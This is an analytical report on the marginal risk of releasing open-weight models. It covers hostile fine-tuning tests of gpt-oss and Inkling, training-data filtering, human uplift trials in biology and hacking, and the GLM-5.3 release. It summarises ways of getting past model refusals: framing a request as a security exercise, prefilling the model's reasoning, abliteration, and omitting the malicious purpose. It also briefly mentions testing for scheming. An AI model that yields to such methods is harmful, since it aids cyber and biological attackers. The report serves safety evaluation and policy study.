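OpenAI concluded that publishing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability but would not significantly advance what open-weight models could do. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also concluded that the fine-tuned versions were below the High level in both biology and hacking.

The first conclusion is weaker than the second because it depends on which version of gpt-oss is compared. After fine-tuning, gpt-oss was generally the most capable open-weight model in the biology tests. The published version, without web access, had an equal or near-equal on most of them. OpenAI argues that comparing the published version is fairer, since the other models had no extra training or web access either. But an attacker would choose the model that is most dangerous after fine-tuning, and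 nobody knows which one that was, because OpenAI lacked the capacity to fine-tune the others.

OpenAI also added comparison models during the study, starting mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528 and adding Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 when they came out partway through. According to the model card, these two had advanced far enough that gpt-oss did not significantly exceed the best open-weight models. OpenAI might therefore have judged the same weights less favourably a few weeks earlier.

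OpenAI was right to add other companies' open models to the comparison, since attackers could already download them. But this meant that the baseline depended on what those companies had released, however carefully or carelessly they had decided to publish. Özcan and colleagues criticised this as a "moving target". Their criticism doesn't affect the separate check against the High level.

OpenAI also asked for outside criticism before publishing. It gave an early draft and some non-public details to SecureBio, the evaluation group METR and the computer scientist Daniel Kang, and held a one-hour question session with them. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers considered most urgent. In response, it added training data on laboratory mistakes and a test whose answers the model could not have seen, updated an old virology test, and tried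 running the model with better supporting software. The reviewers improved the study, but it was not an independent audit because OpenAI chose them and decided which recommendations to follow.

The researchers list several reasons why a determined attacker might do better than they did:

- Their training data were fairly small and left out some skills. The hacking set, for example, contained no previously unknown flaws in real software.
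- They gave the model only basic tools. Other researchers have had more success with software that keeps track of a long task and divides it among several copies of a model.
- They did not restore the dangerous material that OpenAI had filtered out of gpt-oss's original training data, which might have given the model knowledge that it lacked.

They also point out that most of the tests are harmless stand-ins for steps in a real attack, so even exact scores would give only a rough idea of the danger.

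The study supports the fairly narrow conclusion that a team with far more skill than most attackers could not quickly raise gpt-oss's capabilities to High, OpenAI's own threshold for concern. Few people could have done this better than OpenAI, but attackers can keep working on the weights for years and use methods developed after 2025. The researchers expected that even small open-weight models might reach the High level if progress continued. The study is most valuable as a method for other developers to copy, though few have done so. When Casper and colleagues reviewed the field, gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model they knew of whose developer had reported testing it with hostile fine-tuning before release.

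### The Inkling assessment

Thinking Machines Lab has since done something similar. It assessed Inkling and a smaller version, Inkling-Small, with its own tests, outside testers and hostile fine-tuning.

The company's own tests had three parts. One covered hacking and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and checked both what the models knew and whether they could apply it in realistic settings. Another covered general misuse, including tasks in which the models could use tools. The last paired harmful prompts with innocent ones that looked similar, in 17 languages and in text, images and audio. The innocent prompts are useful because a model that refused everything would do very well on the harmful ones alone. The company reports that both models performed in line with other open-weight models in all three parts.

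Four outside organisations tested Inkling before its release:

- FAR.AI tried to get it to help with hacking and with weapons capable of mass casualties.
- Apollo Research looked for signs that it would scheme, sabotage its users' work or behave differently when it recognised a test.
- Scale AI looked for general violations of the company's rules for the model.
- Handshake AI tested how it treated vulnerable users, including people at risk of suicide or with eating disorders.

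The company reports that none of them found a capability that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond that of existing open-weight models, and that where they examined safeguards, they found none that were meaningfully weaker. FAR.AI's work is the most relevant to the severe harms that dominate the debate over open weights.

Thinking Machines Lab then trained versions of both models to comply with harmful requests and repeated the weapons and hacking tests. It reports that these versions gave no new uplift and remained comparable to existing open-weight models. OpenAI had also trained gpt-oss in the dangerous subjects themselves. Thinking Machines Lab describes only training to comply, so its tests show what Inkling does when it stops refusing but not what it could learn from further training. This gap is significant because the company built Inkling for other firms to fine-tune.

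The company's post gives no scores for the published models or the retrained versions. It also doesn't name the open-weight models used for comparison, or give the number of test questions, the amount of fine-tuning, or the size of difference that would have counted as "material." Readers can't tell whether Inkling was well below its rivals or ahead of them by less than the company considered material. The conclusion is still plausible, since Thinking Machines Lab doesn't present Inkling as a leader in any of these skills, but readers can't verify it from the post.

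Thinking Machines Lab's assessment improves on OpenAI's in one respect. OpenAI compared only test scores. Thinking Machines Lab writes that not advancing the frontier of dangerous capability is "important but not sufficient" for a safe release, and says it also considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and sound, ease of customisation or accessibility would make a harmful skill easier to use. But it doesn't explain how it measured these other factors, so it's hard to know how much difference they made.

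### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model

If a model's refusals don't last, a developer can try to limit the dangerous knowledge it learns in the first place. O'Brien and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by removing text related to biological threats from the training data, then attacking the finished models with hostile fine-tuning. The study is the basis for the UK AI Security Institute's estimate that filtering can be more than ten times as effective as defences added after training.

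*Deep Ignorance* filtered the training data in several stages. This saves money because a quick check can clear most documents and leave only the suspicious ones for a slower, more careful check. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model, according to Casper and colleagues, several of whom also worked on *Deep Ignorance*. However, it also removed many harmless documents.

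The filtered models withstood thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, compared with several hundred for the best defences added later. This is a large improvement, but Casper and colleagues point out that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The main obstacle for an attacker may be finding enough suitable text to train on. Collecting and sorting technical papers on a dangerous subject takes time and some expertise, whereas removing refusals requires neither. Nobody has measured how many attackers this obstacle would stop.

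Filtering also does much less if the user supplies the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model could still answer questions about biological threats when the prompt included a textbook or scientific paper containing the answer. A model with web search could find such documents itself. This is a serious problem because, in OpenAI's results, web search was one of the two main reasons that gpt-oss improved in biology.

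It is less clear how much a model with no background in a subject would gain from searching. Human experts are better than beginners at finding answers online, and the same may be true of models. Casper and colleagues knew of no study that had tested this directly in large models. O'Brien and colleagues found that some unlearning methods made it harder for a model to use dangerous information in the prompt, but hostile fine-tuning removed that protection.

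OpenAI's study was less encouraging about data filtering. OpenAI had filtered dangerous material from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. To see whether this mattered, the researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been reduced in this way. After they removed both models' refusals, o4-mini did no better on the biology tests than its general ability would predict.

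This contradicts *Deep Ignorance* less than it might seem to. A model can probably learn most of a subject from half of the available text, because the important facts appear in many places. The two OpenAI models may also have differed in other ways that affected their biology scores. Casper and colleagues suggest that the effect of filtering may depend on its details, but companies publish too few of them for a proper comparison.

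A review by Casper and colleagues found that filtering whole fields of science or engineering out of the training data seems to produce lasting gaps in a model's knowledge. Removing narrower scientific topics does not seem to, perhaps because a model can reconstruct them from the related material that remains. Filtering also seems to do little to reduce general tendencies such as toxicity.

Thinking Machines Lab hypothesizes that filtering training data might work well for biology because much of what a biologist knows comes from specific experiments, such as which conditions work for a certain procedure. A model can't easily deduce such results by reasoning, so it may not know them if the developer leaves out the documents that report them. The company allows that a capable enough model might work out some of what is missing. That possibility becomes more worrying as models improve, so filtering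 that works on today's models may not work on stronger ones.

Filtering a new model does not reduce the risk from unfiltered models that people can already download. It therefore helps most when the new model would otherwise contain more knowledge about biological weapons than any of those models.

### How well the safeguards of closed models hold

How much an open-weight release adds to risk also depends on how much help attackers can already get from closed models. In its assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI compared the model's safeguards with those of GPT-5.5 and three versions of Claude Opus. It tested the American models with their filters on, as the public gets them. GLM-5.2 had its trained refusals but no added filters, as it would if someone ran the weights on their own computers.

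In one test, CAISI sent the models 30 openly malicious requests for help with hacking. GLM-5.2 refused most of them. CAISI then tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks on each model and used the most effective one. GLM-5.2 still complied with only a small share of the requests, and the jailbreak tended to make its answers less detailed.

By contrast, GLM-5.2 never refused when CAISI asked it to build working attacks in ten ExploitBench tasks, each of which could run for up to 300 turns. This is probably because nothing in the tasks sounded criminal, since security professionals build such attacks to test their own systems. An attacker who knows this can leave out the malicious purpose, so even with its safeguards intact, GLM-5.2 would mainly stop careless or inexperienced people.

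In biology, GLM-5.2 answered more of the sensitive questions than the American models, and in more detail, though it answered fewer than the other Chinese models CAISI tested. Public jailbreaks often reduced the detail of its answers here too. CAISI used only prompts and did not train the refusals away, so it calls its results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2.

SaferAI, a non-profit group, found a larger difference. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, which relies on reporting by TechCrunch, describes tests in which GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 at hacking and biology. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks, while Opus 4.7 refused so many of the hacking tasks that SaferAI couldn't complete that part of the evaluation. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos said that the most capable models are not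 necessarily the riskiest.

CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most malicious hacking requests. SaferAI's result probably differs because of how the two groups worded their tasks. SaferAI's biology tasks were dual-use, meaning they also had legitimate purposes, and its hacking tasks may have resembled CAISI's exploit-building tasks more than its openly malicious requests. If so, both evaluations show that GLM-5.2 will carry out such tasks when the request doesn't state a malicious purpose.

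SaferAI's most important finding for marginal risk may be the one about Opus 4.7, because it suggests that safeguards can make a stronger closed model less useful to an ordinary attacker than GLM-5.2. It doesn't prove that the safeguards on Opus 4.7 would stop a persistent attacker, who would reword requests or spread a task over many conversations, because refusing a standard set of tasks is easier than resisting those tactics.

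Other closed models are much less secure. The Next Web also reports that FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which each work on many kinds of harmful request, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. An attacker needs help from only one capable model, so Claude's strong safeguards do little to lower the baseline if another closed model of similar ability has weak ones.

### How closed safeguards change the added risk

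The weaker these safeguards are, the less an open-weight release adds. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that 1,000 people attempt an attack. With the best open-weight model already available, 15 of every 1,000 succeed. A new open-weight model would raise this to 20, and a stronger closed model would raise it to 25 for anyone who can get past its safeguards. If f is the share of attackers who can do so, they keep using the closed model after the release, and only the rest switch to the new open one. The release then adds:

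additional successes = (1 − f) × (20 − 15)

| Share who get past the closed model's safeguards | Successes without the release | Successes with the release | Added by the release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 15 | 20 | 5 |
| Half | 20 | 22.5 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 24 | 24.5 | 0.5 |

A developer can therefore truthfully defend an open-weight release by pointing to the poor safeguards of closed models. But the last row, where the release adds the least risk, also has the highest number of successful attacks.

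An open-weight release can also reduce the benefit of better safeguards on closed models. If providers cut the share of attackers who get past those safeguards from 90% to zero, successes would fall from 24 to 15 without the new open-weight model but only from 24.5 to 20 with it, a drop half as large.

In reality, f varies by attacker and by kind of harm. A skilled hacker who can describe an attack as routine security work may get a lot of help from a closed model. A beginner who types an openly malicious request gets very little, and so gains more from an open-weight model whose refusals someone else has removed. Biology may also differ from hacking, because fewer ordinary customers need help with dangerous pathogens, so a provider can block more requests without losing much business.

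Current evaluations don't estimate f well. CAISI and SaferAI measured how often models refuse fixed sets of tasks, not the share of determined people who eventually get what they want. A more useful experiment would give two groups the same goal and the same amount of time, with one group using a closed model with all its safeguards on and the other using an open-weight model with its refusals removed. The difference in what they achieved would be much closer to marginal risk than any comparison of refusal rates.

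## Trials that measure how much a model helps people

An uplift trial measures how much better people do at a task when they can use a model. Researchers recruit people with similar backgrounds and randomly assign them to two groups. One group can use the model, while the control group can use only the other resources the researchers allow, usually a web browser with its AI features blocked. Everyone gets the same task, and assessors score the results without knowing which group each person was in. Because the groups were assigned at random, a large difference between them is probably due to the model rather than the people.

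These trials come closer to measuring marginal risk than benchmarks do, because a benchmark measures what a model can do by itself. METR (2026) notes that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, but that it remained unclear whether a novice could use such a model to do laboratory work that was otherwise beyond them. A novice may not know what to ask, or may not notice a wrong answer. A trial also provides a baseline, which is the control group's success rate. In the formula for marginal risk, that rate estimates q, and the success rate of the group with the model estimates p.

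Nearly all published trials give the control group only internet access, so they compare the model with a pre-AI baseline and don't isolate the effect of a single release.

### Trials with written plans

Most of the early trials asked people to write a plan for a biological attack, which experts then scored. RAND, an American research institute, published one in January 2024. It randomly assigned 15 small teams to use either the internet alone or the internet and a language model from the summer of 2023. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two groups' plans did not differ significantly in viability (p = 0.64). If the models made no difference, luck would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed about 64% of the time. The teams used public versions of the models and had trouble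 with refusals, so the trial was partly a test of the safeguards.

OpenAI published a larger trial the same month, with 50 biologists who had PhDs and 50 students. Half of each group could use only the internet, and the other half could also use GPT-4. Accuracy scores, out of 10, were 0.88 points higher with GPT-4 among the biologists and 0.25 points higher among the students. Completeness scores were 0.82 and 0.41 points higher. None of these differences was statistically significant. If the pattern is real, people who already know some biology gain more from a model than beginners do, and risk estimates would need to account for that difference.

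Anthropic found a much bigger effect in 2025, when it tested how much Claude Opus 4 helped people plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Participants with the model scored about two and a half times as high as those with only the internet, which contributed to Anthropic's decision to release Opus 4 under stricter protections. But each group had only about 8 to 10 people, so one or two unusually able participants could have moved the average a lot. In a 2026 trial with 33 PhD biologists, Anthropic reported average scores of 0.64 out of 1 with a model and 0.37 without, a significant difference, but the graders considered none of the plans fully workable.

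The largest trial of this kind comes from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights. Gupta and colleagues collected usable plans from 527 red teams, meaning participants who play the attacker, and covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For most of these, participants needed at least one college course in a relevant subject but could not have finished a degree in it. The trial had three groups:

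- The first planned without the model on one day and revised the plan with the model on the next.
- The second planned without the model and then stopped.
- The third had the model from the start.

Comparing the third group's plans with the other two groups' first-day plans shows how much the model helps someone write a plan from scratch. Comparing the two versions of the first group's plans shows how much it helps someone improve an existing plan. The second comparison is weaker because nobody revised a plan without the model, so any improvement might have come from the extra day's work.

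Gupta and colleagues confirmed a material gain only for radiological weapons. But in all four areas, some model-assisted plans were rated as equivalent to instructions from an expert teacher. So a model can give expert-level instructions and still add little, presumably because the control group found much of the same material online. A test that graded only the model's answers would not have shown this.

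### Novices working at a computer

The clearest evidence that models help novices comes from computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) asked 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments to work through eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Scale AI, which tests models and sells training data, ran the study jointly with SecureBio. Participants who were given models could switch between several leading closed models of mid-2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

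Accuracy rose from about 5% with the internet alone to over 17% with the models. The paper's figure of "4.16 times more accurate" (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) is an odds ratio; the ratio of the accuracies is closer to 3.5. On a test of practical virology, novices scored 0.277 with models and 0.051 without, while experts without models scored 0.222.

The comparison with experts is less impressive because experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while novices had up to an hour and a half. The virology result also rests on only ten of the 57 participants, though each answered many questions. These ten, who had no science background, took the short-answer and multiple-choice tests, alternating between working with and without models. The other 47 did the coding and design tasks. Some participants also had experience testing language models, which most novices don't have.

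Models showed no benefit on one task, a long virology design exercise in which participants scored 0.534 with models and 0.582 without. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the scientific paper that the exercise was based on, and they suspect this removed most of the advantage because nobody had to search for the paper. If they are right, much of what the models contributed on other tasks was finding and explaining published information.

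### What participants said about safeguards

Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of participants with models had little difficulty getting past safeguards. To get this figure, they had a language model label the notes participants wrote after each task, and counted the people whose notes gave no sign of such difficulty. A reliable figure would be very important for marginal risk, but inferring it from notes is less reliable than asking participants directly in a survey.

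The suggested topics for the notes included times when a model was unhelpful, but not safeguards. Some participants may have met refusals and not mentioned them. Others may never have triggered a safeguard, since many of the questions read like ordinary laboratory problems. Anyone refused by one model could also try another. When the researchers ran four models on the long virology exercise without human participants, two refused most or all of the prompts.

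The notes suggest that safeguards rarely stopped novices who used several models and asked harmless-looking questions, but they don't show how often safeguards would stop someone who needed help with an actual weapon.

### Novices in a laboratory

Active Site, a research group in Massachusetts, tested whether models help people do laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports on 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. Seventy-six could use only the internet, and 77 could also use the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

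The researchers told participants what to achieve, but participants had to work out a method and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The tasks used harmless materials to model parts of the process for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

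| Task | Succeeded, internet only | Succeeded, with models | p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% | 0.33 |
| Growing human cells | 55% | 69% | 0.06 |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% | 0.75 |
| Producing a harmless virus | 12% | 18% | 0.19 |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 0.29 |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.76 |

Only five people in the internet group and four in the model group completed the core tasks. With so few successes, the data are compatible with models cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it (95% interval for the ratio, 0.24 to 2.62). The researchers had designed the trial expecting much higher completion rates, 19% in the internet group and 40% in the model group. Outside experts and forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%.

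Other measures suggest that the models helped a little. People with models grew cells successfully about six days earlier on average. Hong and colleagues also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the model group reached the step. They combined the results from all the tasks and estimated that models multiply the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than the main outcome, but it still makes a very large benefit from those models unlikely.

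A smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory, with ten employees who had never worked in this kind of laboratory, also found a possible benefit, but it was not statistically significant.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by large AI developers, was one of the Active Site trial's three funders. Hong and colleagues say funders advised on the design but had no authority over it. The researchers also registered their main outcome in advance and kept assessors from knowing who had used a model, which makes it harder for a funder's preferences to affect the result.

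### Why laboratory gains look smaller

The written and laboratory results are less contradictory than they appear. Suppose a project has a planning stage and a practical stage. A model raises the chance of planning correctly from 50% to 80% but doesn't help with the practical stage, which only 10% of people can do. A trial that scores plans would show a rise of 30 percentage points, while one that scores finished products would show a rise of 3 points, from 5% to 8%. The model multiplies the success rate by 1.6 in both cases, but the second trial would need more than 2,000 people to detect the difference reliably.

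Some laboratory skills are also hard to learn from text. Participants in both of Active Site's groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. People often call this know-how "tacit knowledge" and treat it as a barrier that will keep novices from making weapons. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue that this view is falsely reassuring because the simplest ways to misuse biology need only basic laboratory skills. The trial partly supports them. More than half of the internet group learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be difficult because it depends on tacit knowledge. But few people in either group managed to assemble DNA or produce the virus.

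The models also gave bad advice. In the DNA task, they often suggested the wrong sequences or materials, and novices had no easy way to tell. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a November 2026 review of the transcripts by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans for SecureBio and RAND, found that incorrect advice was frequent. Newer models did better. A 2026 model recommended the right DNA fragments and the right method of joining them, while a mid-2025 model had gotten both wrong.

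I think this is the most important thing to know about the Active Site result.

The trial found no clear benefit partly because it used models from mid-2025, and that result doesn't apply to models that give better advice. The best open-weight models of late 2026 are probably more capable than the closed models in the trial, although nobody has measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in biology.

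Novices may also use models badly. On several of Zhang and colleagues' tests, the best model alone scored well above novices with model access. In Active Site's trial, 40% of the model group never uploaded a picture, and heavier users were not clearly more likely to succeed at growing cells. People with more practice, or with software that guides them, might gain more.

Scoring also differs. Written tests usually give partial credit, so a slightly better plan gets a slightly better score. In the laboratory, someone who fails only at the last step counts as a failure, unless the researchers also track individual steps. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) concludes that estimates from such different kinds of study shouldn't be compared directly. It recommends measuring separately how well people find information, plan, troubleshoot, do the physical work and recover from mistakes.

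### Trials in hacking

Fewer trials have tested how much models help people with hacking. The most relevant one tested an open-weight model, Llama 3.1 405B. In 2024, Meta had 62 of its employees attempt a simulated attack using only the internet, then a second attack using the model as well. Meta found no significant improvement among either experts or novices. However, everyone used the model second, so practice or a difference in difficulty between the two attacks could have affected the result. The model is also far weaker than current ones.

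More recent studies can show how people work with a model, but they were not designed to measure uplift and can't show how much worse people would have done without it. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) followed people who used an AI assistant in a 24-hour hacking contest, and compared them with AI agents that attempted the same challenges alone. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner, 2026) followed a single student with no hacking experience.

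The shortage of trials matters somewhat less for cyberattacks than for biology. A model can carry out a cyberattack by itself, as Kimi K3 did on AISI's simulated network, so benchmarks already cover much of the practical work. In biology, a person still has to do most of that work. But benchmarks don't show whether a novice could set up a cyberattack, choose a real target and avoid getting caught.

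### The missing comparison

None of these trials randomly assigned people to an open-weight or a closed model, or to the same model with or without its safeguards. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026) examines how uplift in biology depends on safeguards, so researchers are working on the second comparison. But nobody seems to have run a large enough trial comparing people with and without a new open-weight model, which is the comparison needed for the marginal risk argument.

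Reflection AI came closest when it tested Beam. Ten people wrote plans with Beam, and ten wrote plans with Kimi K3, which was already available. Kimi K3 is a much better baseline than a search engine, but most participants scored zero, and the groups were too small to detect anything but a very large difference. Even if none of ten people succeed, the true success rate could be as high as 26%.

A better trial would have two main groups. The first would get what an attacker has before the release: web search, the best existing open-weight models with their refusals removed, and closed models with the safeguards that the public faces. The second would get all of this plus the new open-weight model, also with its refusals removed. Participants could use whichever of their tools they liked. The difference in success rates between the groups would estimate p − q directly, and the researchers wouldn't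 have to guess which tool an attacker would choose.

An extra group with only web search would allow comparison with earlier trials. Two more groups could use the same closed model, one with safeguards and one without, to show how much the safeguards limit what people can do.

The main outcome should be whether each participant completes a whole sequence of harmless laboratory tasks within a fixed time, as judged by assessors who don't know which group the participant is in. Researchers should also record the last step each participant reached, since few will complete the whole sequence. They should run the trial separately for novices and for people with some training. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* expects organised groups to turn better information into practical ability more easily than lone actors do, so a trial with novices alone could miss the people for whom a release matters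 most.

### How many people it would need

Suppose 5% of the first group would succeed and the new model would raise this to 10%. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of seeing an effect that isn't there and want an 80% chance of detecting one that is. These choices give the numbers 1.96 and 0.84 in the standard formula:

people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 − 0.05)²

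This comes to 432 people per group, or 864 in total. The formula divides by the square of the difference, so the number of people needed rises quickly as the difference shrinks.

| Success without the new model | Success with it | People per group | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 20% | 73 | 146 |
| 5% | 10% | 432 | 864 |
| 5% | 8% | 1,055 | 2,110 |
| 5% | 6% | 8,146 | 16,292 |

Active Site's trial had 153 people, so it was roughly large enough to detect a rise from 5% to 20%. Of those people, 25 left early or missed too many sessions. With a similar loss, the trial in the second row would need to recruit about 1,030 people to keep 864. If each of those 864 attended as many sessions as Active Site offered, they would spend about 135,000 hours in the laboratory in total.

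A new open-weight model will often be only slightly better than the last one, and no realistic laboratory trial could detect a rise in participants' success rate from 5% to 6%. So a developer that finds "no significant difference" hasn't shown that its release adds no risk. Medical researchers handle a similar problem by deciding in advance on the largest difference they could accept, then checking whether the data rule out anything larger. Developers could do the same, which would also stop trials from looking reassuring merely because they are too small to detect a difference.

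### Ethical limits

Nobody can ethically ask volunteers to make a dangerous pathogen, so a trial has to use harmless substitutes. Active Site also made its tasks biologically unrelated, so participants never combined them into one working process. This was sensible, but it means the trial couldn't test whether someone could connect the steps. The researchers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

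Removing a model's refusals creates another risk, because participants could ask it about things unrelated to the trial. Researchers would need to screen participants, keep the model on supervised computers and monitor conversations. Anyone can download a published open-weight model, but a trial before release would involve weights that nobody else has. To test closed models fairly, researchers would also need the provider's permission to let participants try to get around the safeguards.

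Trials with skilled participants would be more informative, but also more dangerous because these people could do more with what they learned. The results could also help attackers by showing which steps stop most people and which tools get them further. An ethics board approved Active Site's protocol, and a separate group of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security assessed the risks of publishing the paper before it came out.

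These trials are slow, which makes them hard to use in deciding whether to release a model. Active Site finished its laboratory work in August 2025 and published its results the following February, by which time developers had released better models. A developer that waited for such a trial would have to hold back its weights for months. If it released the weights first, an alarming result would come too late to affect that decision.

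## Case study: the release of GLM-5.3

In April 2026, Anthropic announced a model so good at hacking that the company gave access only to selected defenders. At the end of August, the Chinese developer Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which comes close to that model on some of the same tests. The release is a good case for testing the marginal risk argument, because four outside groups have measured the model and its marginal risk still depends on the baseline used.

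### The model Anthropic held back

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and withheld it from commercial release, as Chmura recounts in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (2026). The company was mainly concerned about a jump in the model's ability to build exploits. Its earlier model, Opus 4.6, had found flaws in the part of Firefox that runs code from websites, but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, the model produced 181. On ExploitBench, the test built on 41 known flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, Mythos Preview ran code of its choosing for 21 of them, according to Anthropic. The only other model that had done this at all did so for 2, with special software around it.

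Mythos Preview's skill at security work came from training in coding, reasoning and working independently, not from security training, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. Other developers were therefore likely to produce models with the same skill. Anthropic set up Project Glasswing so that a group including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and more than 40 other organisations could find and fix flaws in their own code before that happened, and gave the group $100 million in usage credits. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's later assessment of the Chinese model, reports that the partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

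Some people thought Anthropic was exaggerating. Epoch AI notes that sceptics pointed to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was publicly available and matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks.

### What Z.ai announced

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safety controls. In the meantime, selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*.

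Z.ai built GLM-5.3 by training GLM-5.2 further. Its model card, *GLM-5.3*, reports that hacking ability developed "faster than we expected." *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains that Z.ai wanted a model that finds software flaws, but the model also became much better at exploiting them. The weights of GLM-5.2, which were already public, were therefore a good enough starting point for this skill, and a well-funded team could in principle have done similar training itself.

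Z.ai said GLM-5.3 had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, including 1,097 of medium to high severity and some about 40 years old, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). Some were in the Linux kernel and in widely used VMware and Apache software. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that researchers from two Chinese universities and several security companies, including Qi An Xin and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab, took part in the tests. Z.ai also opened OpenVuln, a service that uses GLM-5.3 to scan code for flaws.

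The company disclosed much less about how it would decide whether the weights were safe to publish. It described systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. But Z.ai had announced the length of the delay before it finished the checks, and neither the model card nor the launch coverage mentions a result that would have stopped the release. The model card also reports no test of what an attacker could get out of the model through fine-tuning, though such a test is the standard in the framework Z.ai produced with Concordia AI.

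A Concordia AI researcher quoted in ChinaTechNews' *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) said this was the first time, to their knowledge, that a Chinese developer had publicly justified delaying the release of a model's weights on safety grounds. Concordia has worked with Z.ai, so it isn't a disinterested judge, but the delay does seem to have been a real change in practice. The delay could not make the safeguards last, and Z.ai acknowledged at the launch that it would be unable to control how people modified or used GLM-5.3.

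### What CAISI and Anthropic found

CAISI, which does not sell models, published its assessment on 17 September. According to *GLM-5.3*, an article on a hosting company's blog (Blanco, 2026), CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far and placed it about four months behind the American frontier. On ExploitBench, CAISI gave the model three attempts at each flaw and counted the best one. These best scores averaged about 9.8 points out of 16, or 61%.

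Anthropic published its tests on 29 September. GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, while Mythos Preview did so in 56. The difference could easily be due to chance. Anthropic also drew 100 tasks at random from an internal benchmark based on open-source software. GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4% of attempts and Mythos Preview in 6%, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 never did.

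In another test, an expert used GLM-5.3 over the course of a day, giving it less than an hour of attention in total. The model found several previously unknown flaws in a popular browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic says it reported the flaws to the browser's maker. This was a single demonstration, and an amateur might not have got as far, but unlike most of the other outside tests, it involved new flaws in a real product.

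Anthropic also tried three ways of getting past the model's refusals in simulated attacks:

- It told GLM-5.3 that it was taking part in a security exercise. This worked 64% of the time.
- It wrote the beginning of the model's reasoning for it, so that the model carried on as if it had already decided to help. This worked 92% of the time.
- It used a version of the model that had been through "abliteration," an edit to the weights that suppresses whatever makes a model refuse. This worked every time.

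No code ran in these simulations, so the percentages measure how willing the model was to help, not whether an attack would have succeeded. None of the methods worked on Claude models with their safeguards on, but the result of the third comparison was almost certain in advance because nobody outside Anthropic can edit Claude's weights. The results show that simple methods work on GLM-5.3 and not on Claude, but they don't show how well Claude would resist a patient attacker with better methods.

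Anthropic's first attempt at abliteration took about 2,200 hours of chip time, worth roughly $4,400. The edited model refused about 2% to 12% of harmful requests, depending on the test, and lost almost none of its ability. Most attackers wouldn't need to spend that much, because several developers published abliterated versions within days of the release.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and sells closed models, so it benefits if people conclude that open weights are dangerous and that Claude's safeguards are strong. Its capability results are easier to trust than its safeguard results, because CAISI tested GLM-5.3 separately and also found it far better at hacking than earlier open-weight models. Anthropic also had little commercial reason to exaggerate how close a cheaper rival had come to Mythos Preview.

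### What Irregular and Japan's institute found

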